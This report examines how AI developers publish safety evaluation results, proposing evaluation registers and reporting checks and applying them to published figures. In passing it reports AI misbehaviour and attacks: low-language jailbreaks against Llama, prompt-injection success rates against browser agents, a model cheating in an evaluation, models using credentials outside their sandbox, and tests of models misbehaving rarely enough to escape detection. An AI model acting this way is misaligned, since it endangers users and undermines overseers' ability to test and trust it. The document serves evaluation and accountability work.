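Incident rates can be compared between developers only if they publish their exposure, meaning how much their systems were used, and define incidents similarly. If a developer publishes a count without exposure, the rate is unknown, however low the count. Listing near misses in separate rows also helps, because a developer with many near misses and few harms may have safeguards that work.

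Regulators can reduce the penalty for disclosing incidents. In US aviation, the authorities generally waive the sanction for an unintentional violation if the pilot promptly reports it to NASA's reporting system. AI regulators could offer something similar for near misses while still punishing late notice and concealment. They could also require a minimum level of monitoring, so that developers could not lower their incident counts by monitoring less.

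The criticism of OpenAI over Medicare suggests that people already react differently to candour and delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the access itself unacceptable, but he also criticised OpenAI for taking too long and for sending the notice to a public mailbox. Prompt notice would have avoided all of these complaints except the first.

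## Publishing the unfavourable and unfinished evaluations

Developers can omit whole evaluations from a report, just as they can omit single attempts. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical email assistant runs ten safety evaluations on a new version. The assistant improves on seven and gets worse on two, and the team abandons the last one. The developer publishes only the seven and truthfully announces that the assistant improved on every safety evaluation in the report.

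An evaluation register, a list of every evaluation the developer started, would show the rest:

| No. | Evaluation | Version tested | Dates | Status | Failure rate, previous → new | Published, or reason not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Jailbreaks, phishing, poisoned emails and four others | Released version | 2–20 March | Complete | Lower on all seven | Published |
| 8 | Poisoned calendar invitations | Released version | 9–12 March | Complete | 6% → 14% | "Attacks unrealistic", entered 13 March |
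| 9 | Deleting emails without permission | Released version | 10–16 March | Complete | 2% → 5% | "Fix planned", entered 17 March |
| 10 | A week of unsupervised use | Earlier version | 4–11 March | Abandoned after 40 of 200 runs | 4% → 15% | "Too expensive", entered 11 March |

A customer who lets the assistant manage a calendar would want to know about the eighth evaluation before upgrading. The dates matter too, because the team had written the calendar attacks itself and decided they were unrealistic only the day after it saw the result. The tenth evaluation may have cost too much, but the team stopped it when the assistant was failing almost four times as often as before. Six failures in 40 runs don't give a reliable rate, but they are a good reason to finish the test.

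Leaving out the two bad results also makes the evidence of improvement look much stronger than it is. If the new version were no safer overall, and each evaluation were equally likely to improve or worsen, seven out of seven would improve about once in 128 times, and at least seven out of nine about once in 11.

### Keeping the register

The developer should open an entry before the first run, because people are less likely to record a test once it has gone badly. The entry needs the exact versions of the model and the test, the safeguards in place, the start date and a link to the test plan. The developer later adds the status, the result and any reason for not publishing, each with its own date. If the entries are numbered in order, deleting one leaves a gap.

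The developer also needs a rule for what belongs in the register. A reasonable one is to include any test whose result could affect the release or appear in the report. Checks that the test software works don't need an entry, but the developer can't reclassify a test as a software check after seeing the result.

In medicine, researchers have used a register to uncover selective publication. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues checked 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator against the medical journals. The regulator had judged 38 of them positive, and the companies had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, the companies left 22 unpublished and published 11 in a form that made the drug look effective. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that almost every trial had succeeded.

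Repeat runs need their own entries, since a developer could otherwise run a test under several conditions and publish only the best result. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how OpenAI changed benchmark figures around the launch of GPT-6 Astra. A draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, and the published post gave 99.99%. Most of the changes favoured Astra, though two scores for Anthropic's models also rose. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model checkpoint (a copy saved during training), the surrounding software and the run. That may explain the changes, but readers could check only if OpenAI listed every run. These scores measure ability, but the same problem would arise with safety scores.

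Surveys can go wrong in the same way if the developer asks again only when it gets an answer it didn't expect. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three thought it was likely and two thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and the company's risk report gave the result as 0 of 16. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. Anthropic had disclosed the original answers in its system card but not in the risk report, whereas a register would list both rounds of answers.

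### Replaced, saturated and abandoned tests

Developers often have good reasons to stop using a test. The report should still say what happened to it:

- **Replaced tests.** Give the last result, the reason for the change and a comparison between the old and new tests.
- **Saturated tests.** A test is saturated when the models do so well that it no longer separates them. It can still catch a model that gets worse, so the developer should keep running it, perhaps on a sample, and report the number of failures.
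- **Abandoned tests.** Give the number of planned and finished runs, the results so far, the reason for stopping and whether whoever stopped the test had seen those results.
- **Tests on earlier checkpoints.** Identify the checkpoint and describe what changed before release. If later training was meant to fix a failure, repeat that test on the released model, along with some that the earlier checkpoint passed, because training can fix one problem and cause another.

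The last item often matters for outside testing. OpenAI gives outside organisations early checkpoints so that they can finish testing before launch, and their findings may not apply to the model that customers get.

Sometimes a developer finishes a test and then decides that the result is unreliable. In its Opus 4.6 risk report, Anthropic mentioned a test of whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would never see it. Anthropic said it had no confidence in the result because it had not drawn out the model's full ability, and it left out the score. When METR asked, Anthropic confirmed that the score was low. A low score would have looked reassuring, so Anthropic was right not to rely on it. Publishing the score with the same warning would have been better, because readers could then have seen that Anthropic wasn't hiding a bad result.

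### Changing test sets and bridging runs

When a developer replaces a test, readers can no longer directly compare results from one release to the next. Suppose a developer reported last year that its model failed 8% of a jailbreak test. This year it writes a harder test, and the new model fails 12%. The new model might be worse, or the failure rate might have risen only because the test is harder.

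A bridging run settles the question by giving both tests to both models:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8% | 20% |
| New model | 5% | 12% |

The new model is better on both tests, by 38% on the old test and 40% on the new one. The apparent rise from 8% to 12% came entirely from the new test being harder.

If the developer has retired the old test, it can run the new test on both models and link the results. On the new test, the new model's failure rate is 12/20, or 0.6, of the old model's. Multiplying the old model's 8% failure rate on the old test by 0.6 gives an estimated 4.8% for the new model. Statisticians link price indexes this way when the basket of goods changes. The estimate assumes that the new model would have improved by the same proportion on both tests, which the developer can't check without running the old test.

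The two tests can also give conflicting results. If the new model does better on the old test but worse on the new one, it may have learned the old test's particular attacks, and the developer should publish all four rates without linking them. When only the judge has changed, the developer can have both judges score the saved responses, which takes less compute than running the models again. Developers should also run the new test on the old model before withdrawing that model, since nobody outside the company can do so afterwards.

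Anthropic effectively did a bridging run when it tested Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 against both its old and new computer-use attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) comes close. It reports results for four successive models on one benchmark and notes that the older models' values may differ from those at launch. Printing the launch values alongside the new ones would show readers how large the differences are.

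How a developer builds the new test can bias the comparison. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it introduced harder tests, called Production Benchmarks, because its standard ones had become relatively saturated. It built them around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. This is a sensible way to find remaining problems, but it puts the older models at a disadvantage.

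Suppose an old model and a new model each fail 100 of 1,000 prompts, including 50 that both fail. The developer then makes a new test from the 100 prompts the old model failed. If both models respond as before, the old model fails every prompt and the new one fails half, although they were equally safe on the original 1,000. To avoid this bias, the developer can choose prompts that a third model failed, or add a random sample of prompts that the old model passed.

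OpenAI warns that error rates on the harder tests do not represent average use. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it also piloted a check on anonymised conversations broadly representative of recent use. Using both, OpenAI can tell from the hard cases whether the model is improving and from the ordinary conversations how often it fails.

OpenAI also has a web page for following results over time, the *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), which covers disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and the order of priority among conflicting instructions. The hub followed complaints that AI companies were publishing safety reports late or skipping them, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. OpenAI states that the hub contains only a subset of its safety evaluations and that it updates its methods as older ones become saturated. That is a fair warning, but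 readers can't tell how OpenAI chose the subset. Listing the other evaluations would help, even without their results.

### Evidence on unpublished evaluations

Nobody knows how many safety evaluations AI developers run without publishing them. The best available figures count what is public.

SemiAnalysis, a US research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, the firm found published safety results specific to the model for 31 of them (3.6%). For nine models (1.1% of the total), those results were available at or before launch. The firm found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

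The figure depends heavily on the counting rules. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis included 116 research models and did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. If a company releases a model in eight sizes and publishes results only for the largest, its disclosure rate is one in eight. The rule is reasonable because a smaller version may be less safe, but it makes a company that releases many variants look worse than one that releases a single model. SemiAnalysis warned against using these rates to rank the companies' safety.

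The missing results also don't show that the companies skipped the tests. DeepSeek, for example, says it conducts safety evaluations and attack tests, but that general statement isn't a result. When DeepSeek released its v3.2 model without mentioning such tests in the system card, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that outsiders couldn't know whether the company had done them. Some testing in China does happen without published results for named models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work in which CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, tested 15 Chinese models and published the number at each risk level but didn't name most of them.

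SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. The leading American companies publish system cards for major models, but a count of every size and version since 2021 could still produce a low percentage. The 3.6% therefore can't show how far Chinese developers are behind American ones.

Disclosure appears much more common when it is defined more loosely. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open models on Hugging Face and found safety-specific fields in the documentation of 75.2%. Many of these fields contained only general warnings, such as that the model may generate harmful content, and didn't describe the developer's tests or the failures it had seen. A buyer who only counts safety sections will therefore overestimate how often developers report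 results.

Governments also withhold results. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems in an exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* relays an account in WIRED, whose unnamed sources said NIST held back the finished report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and its parent department declined to comment, so the motive remains unconfirmed.

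The report would have been useful even though a count of 139 methods is not a success rate and couldn't have shown which system was safest. Testers who asked in languages such as Telugu and Gujarati got Meta's Llama to explain how to join terrorist groups, and other developers could have checked their own models for the same weakness. Participants also found some categories in NIST's own risk framework too vague to use.

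### Undisclosed changes to safety frameworks

A developer can also avoid an unfavourable result by changing what it promised to test. Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers change these commitments without telling readers.

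Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks and checked each change against the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement. In the eight revisions that came with an account, Zhu found 392 changes that affected the developer's commitments. Of these, 118, or 30%, were silent, meaning that the account did not mention the kind of commitment involved. For another 134, the account mentioned the kind of commitment but not what had changed. Counting those as silent raises the share to 64%. For commitments about testing and evidence, the two figures are 29% and 61%.

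Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that accelerates research used to give a doubling in the pace of progress as an example. The company removed that example and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Without a number, it is harder to tell whether an evaluation result has crossed the threshold.

Zhu traced 12 revisions and found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Under a stricter definition, which counts 64% of the changes as weakenings, developers did not mention 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that developers meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may be more inclined to describe what is new.

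The 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure. Zhu used Claude models to do much of the coding and to check it, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether an account had described a change fully or just in general terms, which affects only the 64% figure. The rates also fall from 30% to 20% and from 64% to 49% if each section of a framework counts once, however many of its commitments changed.

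Anthropic publishes a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, for most revisions of its framework. When Zhu traced one such revision, the redline showed all five important changes, while Anthropic's written summaries omitted two. But Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, in which 27 of 86 changes were unannounced by the lower count. An evaluation register should record which version of the framework applied when each test began, so that readers can compare the result with the original promise.

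### Reasons for withholding results

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of an evaluation private. Publishing a prompt that got a model to help with a biological weapon could help someone build one. Publishing a jailbreak that still works would put users at risk, and test questions lose their value if they end up in training data. Results can also reveal trade secrets, and writing them up takes time that a small company may not have.

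These reasons usually apply to the details of an evaluation and seldom to its existence:

| Reason | What to withhold | What to publish anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous detail | Prompts and responses | Risk area, number of attempts and number of failures |
| A weakness not yet fixed | The method, until a fix or a fixed date | The register entry and the release date |
| Plans to reuse the test | The questions | Counts, a description of the test and some retired questions |
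| Trade secrets | Details of training or customers | Model version and result |
| Cost | A full write-up | The register entry |

Developers can already publish counts without releasing the underlying content. OpenAI measured how often its models misbehave in private conversations and released only the totals. It also measured the same failures on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and 95% of the public rates were within a factor of about 11 of the private ones. The public data were a useful guide despite this wide margin, because the failure rates ranged over a factor of about 10,000. Outsiders can study the public conversations without seeing the private ones.

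Counts can occasionally be sensitive as well. If a developer reveals that 60% of attacks on its biological safeguards succeed, more people may try. The developer could then sensibly delay the result until it has improved the safeguards, as long as the register gives a latest publication date, because a delay without one can easily become permanent.

Developers should mark each redaction and give the reason for it. METR reviewed the five redactions in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 risk report. It considered their scope, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements with Anthropic. METR found the redactions reasonable overall, but thought one needed a more accurate label and Anthropic could have released part of another with little downside.

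A stronger objection to registers is that they could discourage testing. If every bad result becomes public, a developer may run fewer difficult tests or run them informally and leave them off the register. This risk is real, particularly for exploratory work, where most ideas fail and readers could easily misread a list of half-finished tests. Developers could report exploratory tests as a count by topic and reserve full entries for tests that inform a release. They could also give an auditor the complete register and publish a shorter one. A company that avoids testing would have few entries in its register, which buyers and regulators could notice.

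### What outside review guarantees

An outside reviewer can look at material that the developer won't publish, but the developer often controls what the reviewer sees and says. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that companies usually grant access to private information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI companies and would benefit from more auditing, but the contracts that have become public support their claims.

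OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its agreements with testers. Testers need written approval to publish, and the outputs of any unreleased model version are confidential. OpenAI offers to pay testers and says payment never depends on the results. In one extract, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

The rule on unreleased versions matters most for unfavourable results. If a tester finds a serious flaw in an early checkpoint and OpenAI releases a corrected version, the original finding stays confidential. OpenAI may well approve its publication, but the tester can't insist. A register would at least show that somebody had tested the earlier checkpoint.

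METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how such terms work in practice. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version of it without guardrails, and the model's raw written reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. The two organisations informally understood that this review was about confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. The arrangement did not stop METR from publishing its finding about the model's cheating.

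However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It still supports this kind of evaluation as a way to try out the process without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

When a developer can veto reviews, readers of the published ones can't tell how many others it blocked. Anthropic had a general veto over METR's review of the Opus 4.6 risk report, but it let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way. If Anthropic had then blocked the review, people would have known it was missing. Developers should routinely let reviewers disclose that a review is under way, because this protects against selective publication without revealing anything confidential.

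Reviewers can also make information public. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and it told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. METR published that figure, along with the reassuring result of a basic human check on the environments the scan had missed. But METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each piece of private information in its report. METR's check on the redactions covered passages Anthropic had written and then hidden, not evaluations Anthropic never mentioned.

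To look for omitted evaluations, an auditor needs the full register and a way to test whether it is complete. For example, it could compare the register with computing records and ask about large test runs that have no entry. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access to private information, disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and the public would get a redacted one. Brundage and colleagues also describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two not yet feasible.

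### Publication duties in the EU and California

The EU and California both require developers of the most capable models to disclose some information about their evaluations. In the EU, the details of this requirement are in the same voluntary code of practice that sets the deadlines for reporting incidents.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | A full report to the EU's AI Office, and a public summary where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | A public summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when a large developer releases a new frontier model |
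| Outside evaluation | Expected, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator | No duty to hire an evaluator, but large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Withheld material | Developers may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken safeguards | Developers may redact for reasons such as trade secrets and security, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years |
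| Changes to the safety framework | A changelog explaining how and why, with the update sent to the AI Office within five business days | The new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change |

Neither set of rules requires a public list of every evaluation a developer started. A developer could summarise its completed assessments and leave out an abandoned test, or one run only on an earlier checkpoint. The rules also focus on the most serious risks, so the email assistant's trouble with calendar invitations would probably fall outside both.

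Requiring developers to explain changes to their frameworks has not obviously made those changes easier to follow. Using the stricter definition, Zhu found that 60% of changes were silent in three revisions before California's law took effect, and 67% in five revisions afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but a developer can justify a revision in general terms without listing what changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Regulators could apply the same rule to evaluations by asking for the register along with the summary.

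## Writing the report and checking someone else's

Once a developer has its counts, margins of error and register entries, it has to put them in a document that outsiders can check. Several groups have proposed standard forms for this, which differ in what they require on denominators, exclusions, separate results and uncertainty.

### Five reporting standards

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A developer that follows STREAM reports the number of test items and runs, a measure of uncertainty, the exact model version and the safeguards in place. It also states what evidence would disprove its conclusions and whether it registered those conditions beforehand. If a detail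 is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and then, in *EvalCards*, designed a short summary for readers with different levels of expertise. The summary lists the languages tested, each benchmark score with its metric and prompting method, and any outside risk assessment. It has no columns for the number of test items, exclusions or margins of error.

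*Evaluation Cards*, a separate project with a similar name, fills in its records automatically from published results. It traces each score from a benchmark family down to a specific subset and scoring rule. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on the MATH benchmark to accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500.

Kaur's template has the strictest requirements for numbers. The developer completes its 22 fields once for each model and category of harm. They include the exact numbers of independent trials and harmful events, counted in the same unit, and upper limits with and without an adjustment for related prompts. The developer also states the strongest claim the result supports.

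*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding five questions to the author checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors who claim that an advanced model is safe enough would describe exactly which system they tested and give a margin of error for every number. They would publish their test materials by default, or show dangerous ones to a confidential panel. If even that were impossible, they could mention the result as background but couldn't use it to argue that the model is below a danger threshold. This rule is sensible because it limits the claim to what somebody else can check. But the checklist would apply only to conference papers, not to the system cards that companies publish themselves.

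| | Denominators | Exclusions | Separate results | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Number of items and runs | No entry | Results under other test conditions | Required |
| EvalCards, by Dhar and colleagues | No entry | No entry | By benchmark and prompting method | No entry |
| *Evaluation Cards* | No dedicated check | No dedicated check | By subset and scoring rule | No dedicated check |
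| Kaur's template | Exact trials and events | No entry | By category of harm | Two upper limits and statistical power |
| NeurIPS proposal, by Vishwarupe and colleagues | No separate question | No separate question | By claim | Required for every number |

None of the five has a separate entry for unscored attempts in its main form or checklist. A developer could complete any of them without mentioning that a tenth of its planned attacks have no outcome. The easiest fix is to attach a disposition table to whichever form the developer uses.

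### Trials on real reports

Kaur reviewed nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025, from the GPT-4 technical report to the system card for Claude Opus 4. The nine documents gave an exact numerator and denominator for only one yes-or-no measure of harm, presumably Anthropic's four flagged prompts out of 328 for Claude 2, which Kaur analyses in the same paper. None described how strongly the results for related prompts depended on one another, so readers couldn't adjust the margins of error to account for this.

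The review is preliminary and predates the 2026 system cards, some of which give more counts. Kaur is developing the full audit separately. thezvi quotes a count from Anthropic's November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 13 of 16 participants in a biology exercise said they couldn't have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. The count is exact, but it records opinions about the model's usefulness, so it wouldn't add to Kaur's total.

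The largest trial is *Evaluation Cards*, which covers about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models, including many results unrelated to safety. For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the public record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold about half the time. Missing settings could explain some of those differences.

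*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three came out before STREAM, so the comparison gives a baseline for later reports but can't show whether STREAM improves reporting.

Dhar and colleagues tried their format on three models. The card for OLMo 2 7B Instruct, an open model, has a single safety score of 80.6 with no metric, and a reader can't tell whether it comes from 50 prompts or 5,000. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base has "N.A." in every safety field, which is still useful because a buyer can see at once that there is no safety result to rely on.

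*MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for using language models in high-stakes fields, includes a card that its developers completed for their own system. In a test on 30 reports, the system averaged 0.92 across all scoring criteria, but it would have failed a minimum of 0.80 on two criteria, comparing methods and describing limitations. The developers recorded this and admitted that they had not set minimum scores in advance, although their framework requires this.

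The NeurIPS proposal uses an invented submission as an illustration. In one of the submission's claims, extra training "reduces" a model's refusal rate from 71% to 94%, which is an increase. The claim includes a 95% interval for the difference, 19.4 to 26.7 percentage points, but not the number of prompts. Under the usual formula for two independent samples, an interval that narrow would need about 760 prompts per model. The prompts supposedly come from part of HarmBench, which has only 400 in total according to Kaur. A reader who had the counts would have noticed the problem immediately.

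### A completed report for model A

Suppose that most of the 100 missing attacks on model A, the hypothetical model from the section on missing attempts, were conversations that the test software cut off early. The first half of a one-page report would describe the test:

| Entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | How often these attacks get harmful help from model A as customers will use it |
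| System | Release version of 4 May, with all safeguards on |
| Plan | Dated 6 May, before the first run; no changes since |
| Success | A reply gives practical help with the harmful request |
| Unit and budget | One direct request with one reply, or one conversation of up to ten messages that stops at the first success; one run of each |
| Attacker | Staff wrote the direct requests; an AI attacker that adapts to each reply ran the conversations |
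| Judge | An AI grader; experts checked all 45 successes and a random 200 of the 855 failures, and agreed every time |
| Other tests | The register lists six evaluations for this release: five published, one due by 30 June |

The second half would give the results:

| | Direct requests | Multi-turn tests | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |
| Cut off before the last message | 0 | 58 | 58 |
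| Staff stopped the run | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Technical failure | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Judge could not score the reply | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Scored | 600 | 300 | 900 |
| Successful attacks | 6 | 39 | 45 |
| Rate among scored | 1.0% | 13.0% | 5.0% |
| 95% interval for chance | 0.4% to 2.2% | 9.4% to 17.3% | 3.7% to 6.6% |
| Bounds for missing outcomes | 1.0% to 4.2% | 10.3% to 31.3% | 4.5% to 14.5% |

A headline rate of 5.0% would be correct, but readers wouldn't learn that multi-turn attacks succeeded 13 times as often as direct requests. The average is low because two thirds of the scored attacks were direct requests.

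Readers also wouldn't learn that 80 of the 100 missing attacks were multi-turn. Coverage was 97% for direct requests and 79% for multi-turn tests, so the average gave too much weight to direct requests, which are easier for the model to resist. If the missing attacks of each kind had succeeded as often as the scored attacks of that kind, the overall rate would be 5.6%. The true rate could be higher still, because the software cut off the longest conversations and staff may have stopped the ones that were going badly.

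The judge adds some uncertainty too. The experts found no missed successes among the 200 failures they checked, but at 95% confidence, the full 855 failures could still include up to about 11.

The evidence supports a statement like this:

> Model A gave harmful help in response to 6 of 600 scored direct requests (1.0%) and 39 of 300 scored multi-turn attacks (13.0%). Another 20 direct requests and 80 multi-turn attacks have no outcome, so the rates for all planned attacks could be as high as 4.2% and 31.3%.

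The developer can't claim that model A blocks 95% of attacks, because that assumes real attackers use the same mix of attacks as the test and that the missing attacks would have succeeded at the same rate as the scored ones. If a press release has room for only one result, the developer should use the multi-turn rate with its upper bound.

### A check for outside readers

An outside reader can check a published safety rate in six steps. The order matters because later steps use numbers from earlier ones.

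1. Reconstruct the denominator. Find the number of cases behind each percentage and what counts as one case. If the report doesn't give the number, the percentages may reveal it, as with the 14 goals in Anthropic's computer-use test. VentureBeat reports that attackers with 200 attempts broke Claude Opus 4.6 in that test 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which is probably a difference of only three goals. An approximate denominator is sometimes enough. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios, in which Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its permitted area in 3.1% and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. The gap is about four scenarios, which chance could easily explain. Mythos 5.1 did so in 21%, and chance can't explain that.

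2. Find the missing cases. Subtract the scored attempts from the planned ones, for each system and each kind of test. If the report gives only scored attempts, look for phrases such as "valid runs" or "after filtering", and check whether some systems have fewer cases than others.

3. Match the attempt budgets. In the same computer-use test, the success rate without safeguards was 17.8% after one attempt, so comparing that with another model's rate after 200 would be meaningless. Use the latest version of the report, because budgets can change after publication. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its Opus 4.8 card, which had given a limit of one million tokens (word fragments) where the budget was in fact unlimited. Check the model version as well. For many of the dangerous-capability tests in its Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic used whichever training snapshot scored highest. That is cautious, because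 a high score on those tests is alarming. Choosing the snapshot with the lowest attack success rate would have the opposite effect.

4. Compare the strata. Look for results that moved in opposite directions. In multi-turn tests, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 had improved on conversations about biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. An average over all three could have shown no change.

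5. Compute the bound. Count every missing outcome against the developer's claim. If the number of missing outcomes is unknown, work out how many it would take to change the conclusion. For a developer that reports 45 successes in 900 attacks, 50 unreported successes would double the rate to 10%.

6. Look for dropped tests. Compare the contents page with the previous system card, the developer's safety framework and any register. Read broad claims closely. When Anthropic compares Opus 5.5 with Opus 5, its claim covers "every prompt injection evaluation we report", which leaves open how the model did on any that Anthropic didn't report.

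### The check applied to Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. The model was still in use in November, when Help Net Security reported that Anthropic uses it to answer cybersecurity requests that the newer Fable 5.2 blocks. One table in the card covers prompt injection against browser agents. VentureBeat quotes these success rates per attempt, with the models' extended reasoning on:

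| | Safeguards | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 31.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Off | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | On | 0.5% |

With safeguards on and extended reasoning off, no attack on Opus 4.8 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios.

A reader can confirm that the denominator in the table is attempts. One scenario out of 129 is 0.8%, so 0.5% can't be a share of scenarios. Neither can 31.5%, since the nearest possible shares are 31.0% and 31.8%. The reader can't work out the number of attempts from the percentages, but if the attacker had ten per scenario, as in the Opus 4.6 card, there were 1,290, and 0.5% is six or seven successes. Those could have come from as few as one scenario or as many as seven, which is between 0.8% and 5.4% of the scenarios. Anthropic's table also gives rates per scenario, and a buyer should use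 those to judge how many situations are unsafe.

A reader can't tell from the percentages how many attempts are missing. If Anthropic counted only the attacks that a model viewed, as it has in this test before, the denominator may differ between models. Without the number of planned and viewed attempts for each model, a reader can't calculate worst-case bounds.

The budgets are probably the same within the table, but a reader should confirm that before comparing Opus 4.8 with the other models. The same applies to the Opus 5 result that The Decoder reported. That result also covers 129 scenarios, which suggests Anthropic reused them, but the attacker or number of attempts may have changed.

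Anthropic breaks the results down by safeguards and extended reasoning, which are the most useful breakdowns for a buyer. Readers can't tell from these figures whether some kinds of website or attack are more dangerous than others.

The reader can calculate an upper limit on the attack success rate from the result with no successes. If the 129 scenarios are independent and none is missing, the limit is 2.3% of similar scenarios for an attacker with the same skill and budget.

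There is no sign that Anthropic dropped a prompt injection test. The contents page of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system card lists tests for tool use, coding, computer use and browsers, and VentureBeat found results for all four in the Opus 4.8 card. This comparison can't detect a test that Anthropic never published.

The reader can conclude that, in this test with extended reasoning on, Anthropic's safeguards cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. A drop that large is hard to attribute to chance, but the reader would need the missing attempts to rule out every other explanation.

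### Criticisms of standard forms

A developer can fill out a reporting form perfectly for a bad test. Suppose it sends a model 1,000 mildly rude requests, scores every reply and finds none harmful. Its report would show full coverage and a narrow margin of error, but provide no evidence about serious misuse. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not of the tests themselves.

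Good forms still make a bad test easier to spot. STREAM requires an example test item and an explanation of the threat the test represents, and either would expose the rude requests. Kaur's template has a field for how often the same attack succeeds against a model known to be dangerous, which would expose an attack too weak to be informative. Kaur also wants independent evaluators to judge whether a test's design supports the developer's claim, because a form can't do that by itself.

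Critics also worry that staff will fill in the boxes without thinking. Kaur's own template could mislead staff who do this, because it defines m as the number of responses per prompt and then uses m to calculate the effective sample size. A developer that draws one response per prompt would enter 1 and find that its sample needs no adjustment, even if it wrote all 520 prompts from 20 templates. Elsewhere in the paper, m is the average number of related prompts in a group, which would be 26 here.

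No form can guarantee careful answers, but forms that require numbers are harder to fill in carelessly than forms that require a yes or no. False numbers are easier to catch than vague assurances. In a disposition table, for example, the rows have to add up to the planned total, so anyone can check the arithmetic. Vishwarupe and colleagues would also let reviewers challenge an author's answers and reject a paper that claimed secrecy in bad faith.

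A more practical problem is the time and effort these reports take. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers write them on tight commercial schedules, often with several teams involved. *Evaluation Cards* warns that manual forms duplicate work and that few developers have adopted them.

Much of the work can be quick if the developer kept good records. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that most authors would need minutes to confirm that the questions they propose don't apply, and that the others might need several hours. McCaslin and colleagues supply a three-page template and argue that a shared standard saves time by settling what to include. Automatic tools like those behind *Evaluation Cards* can fill in some fields, but they can't recover a count that nobody published.

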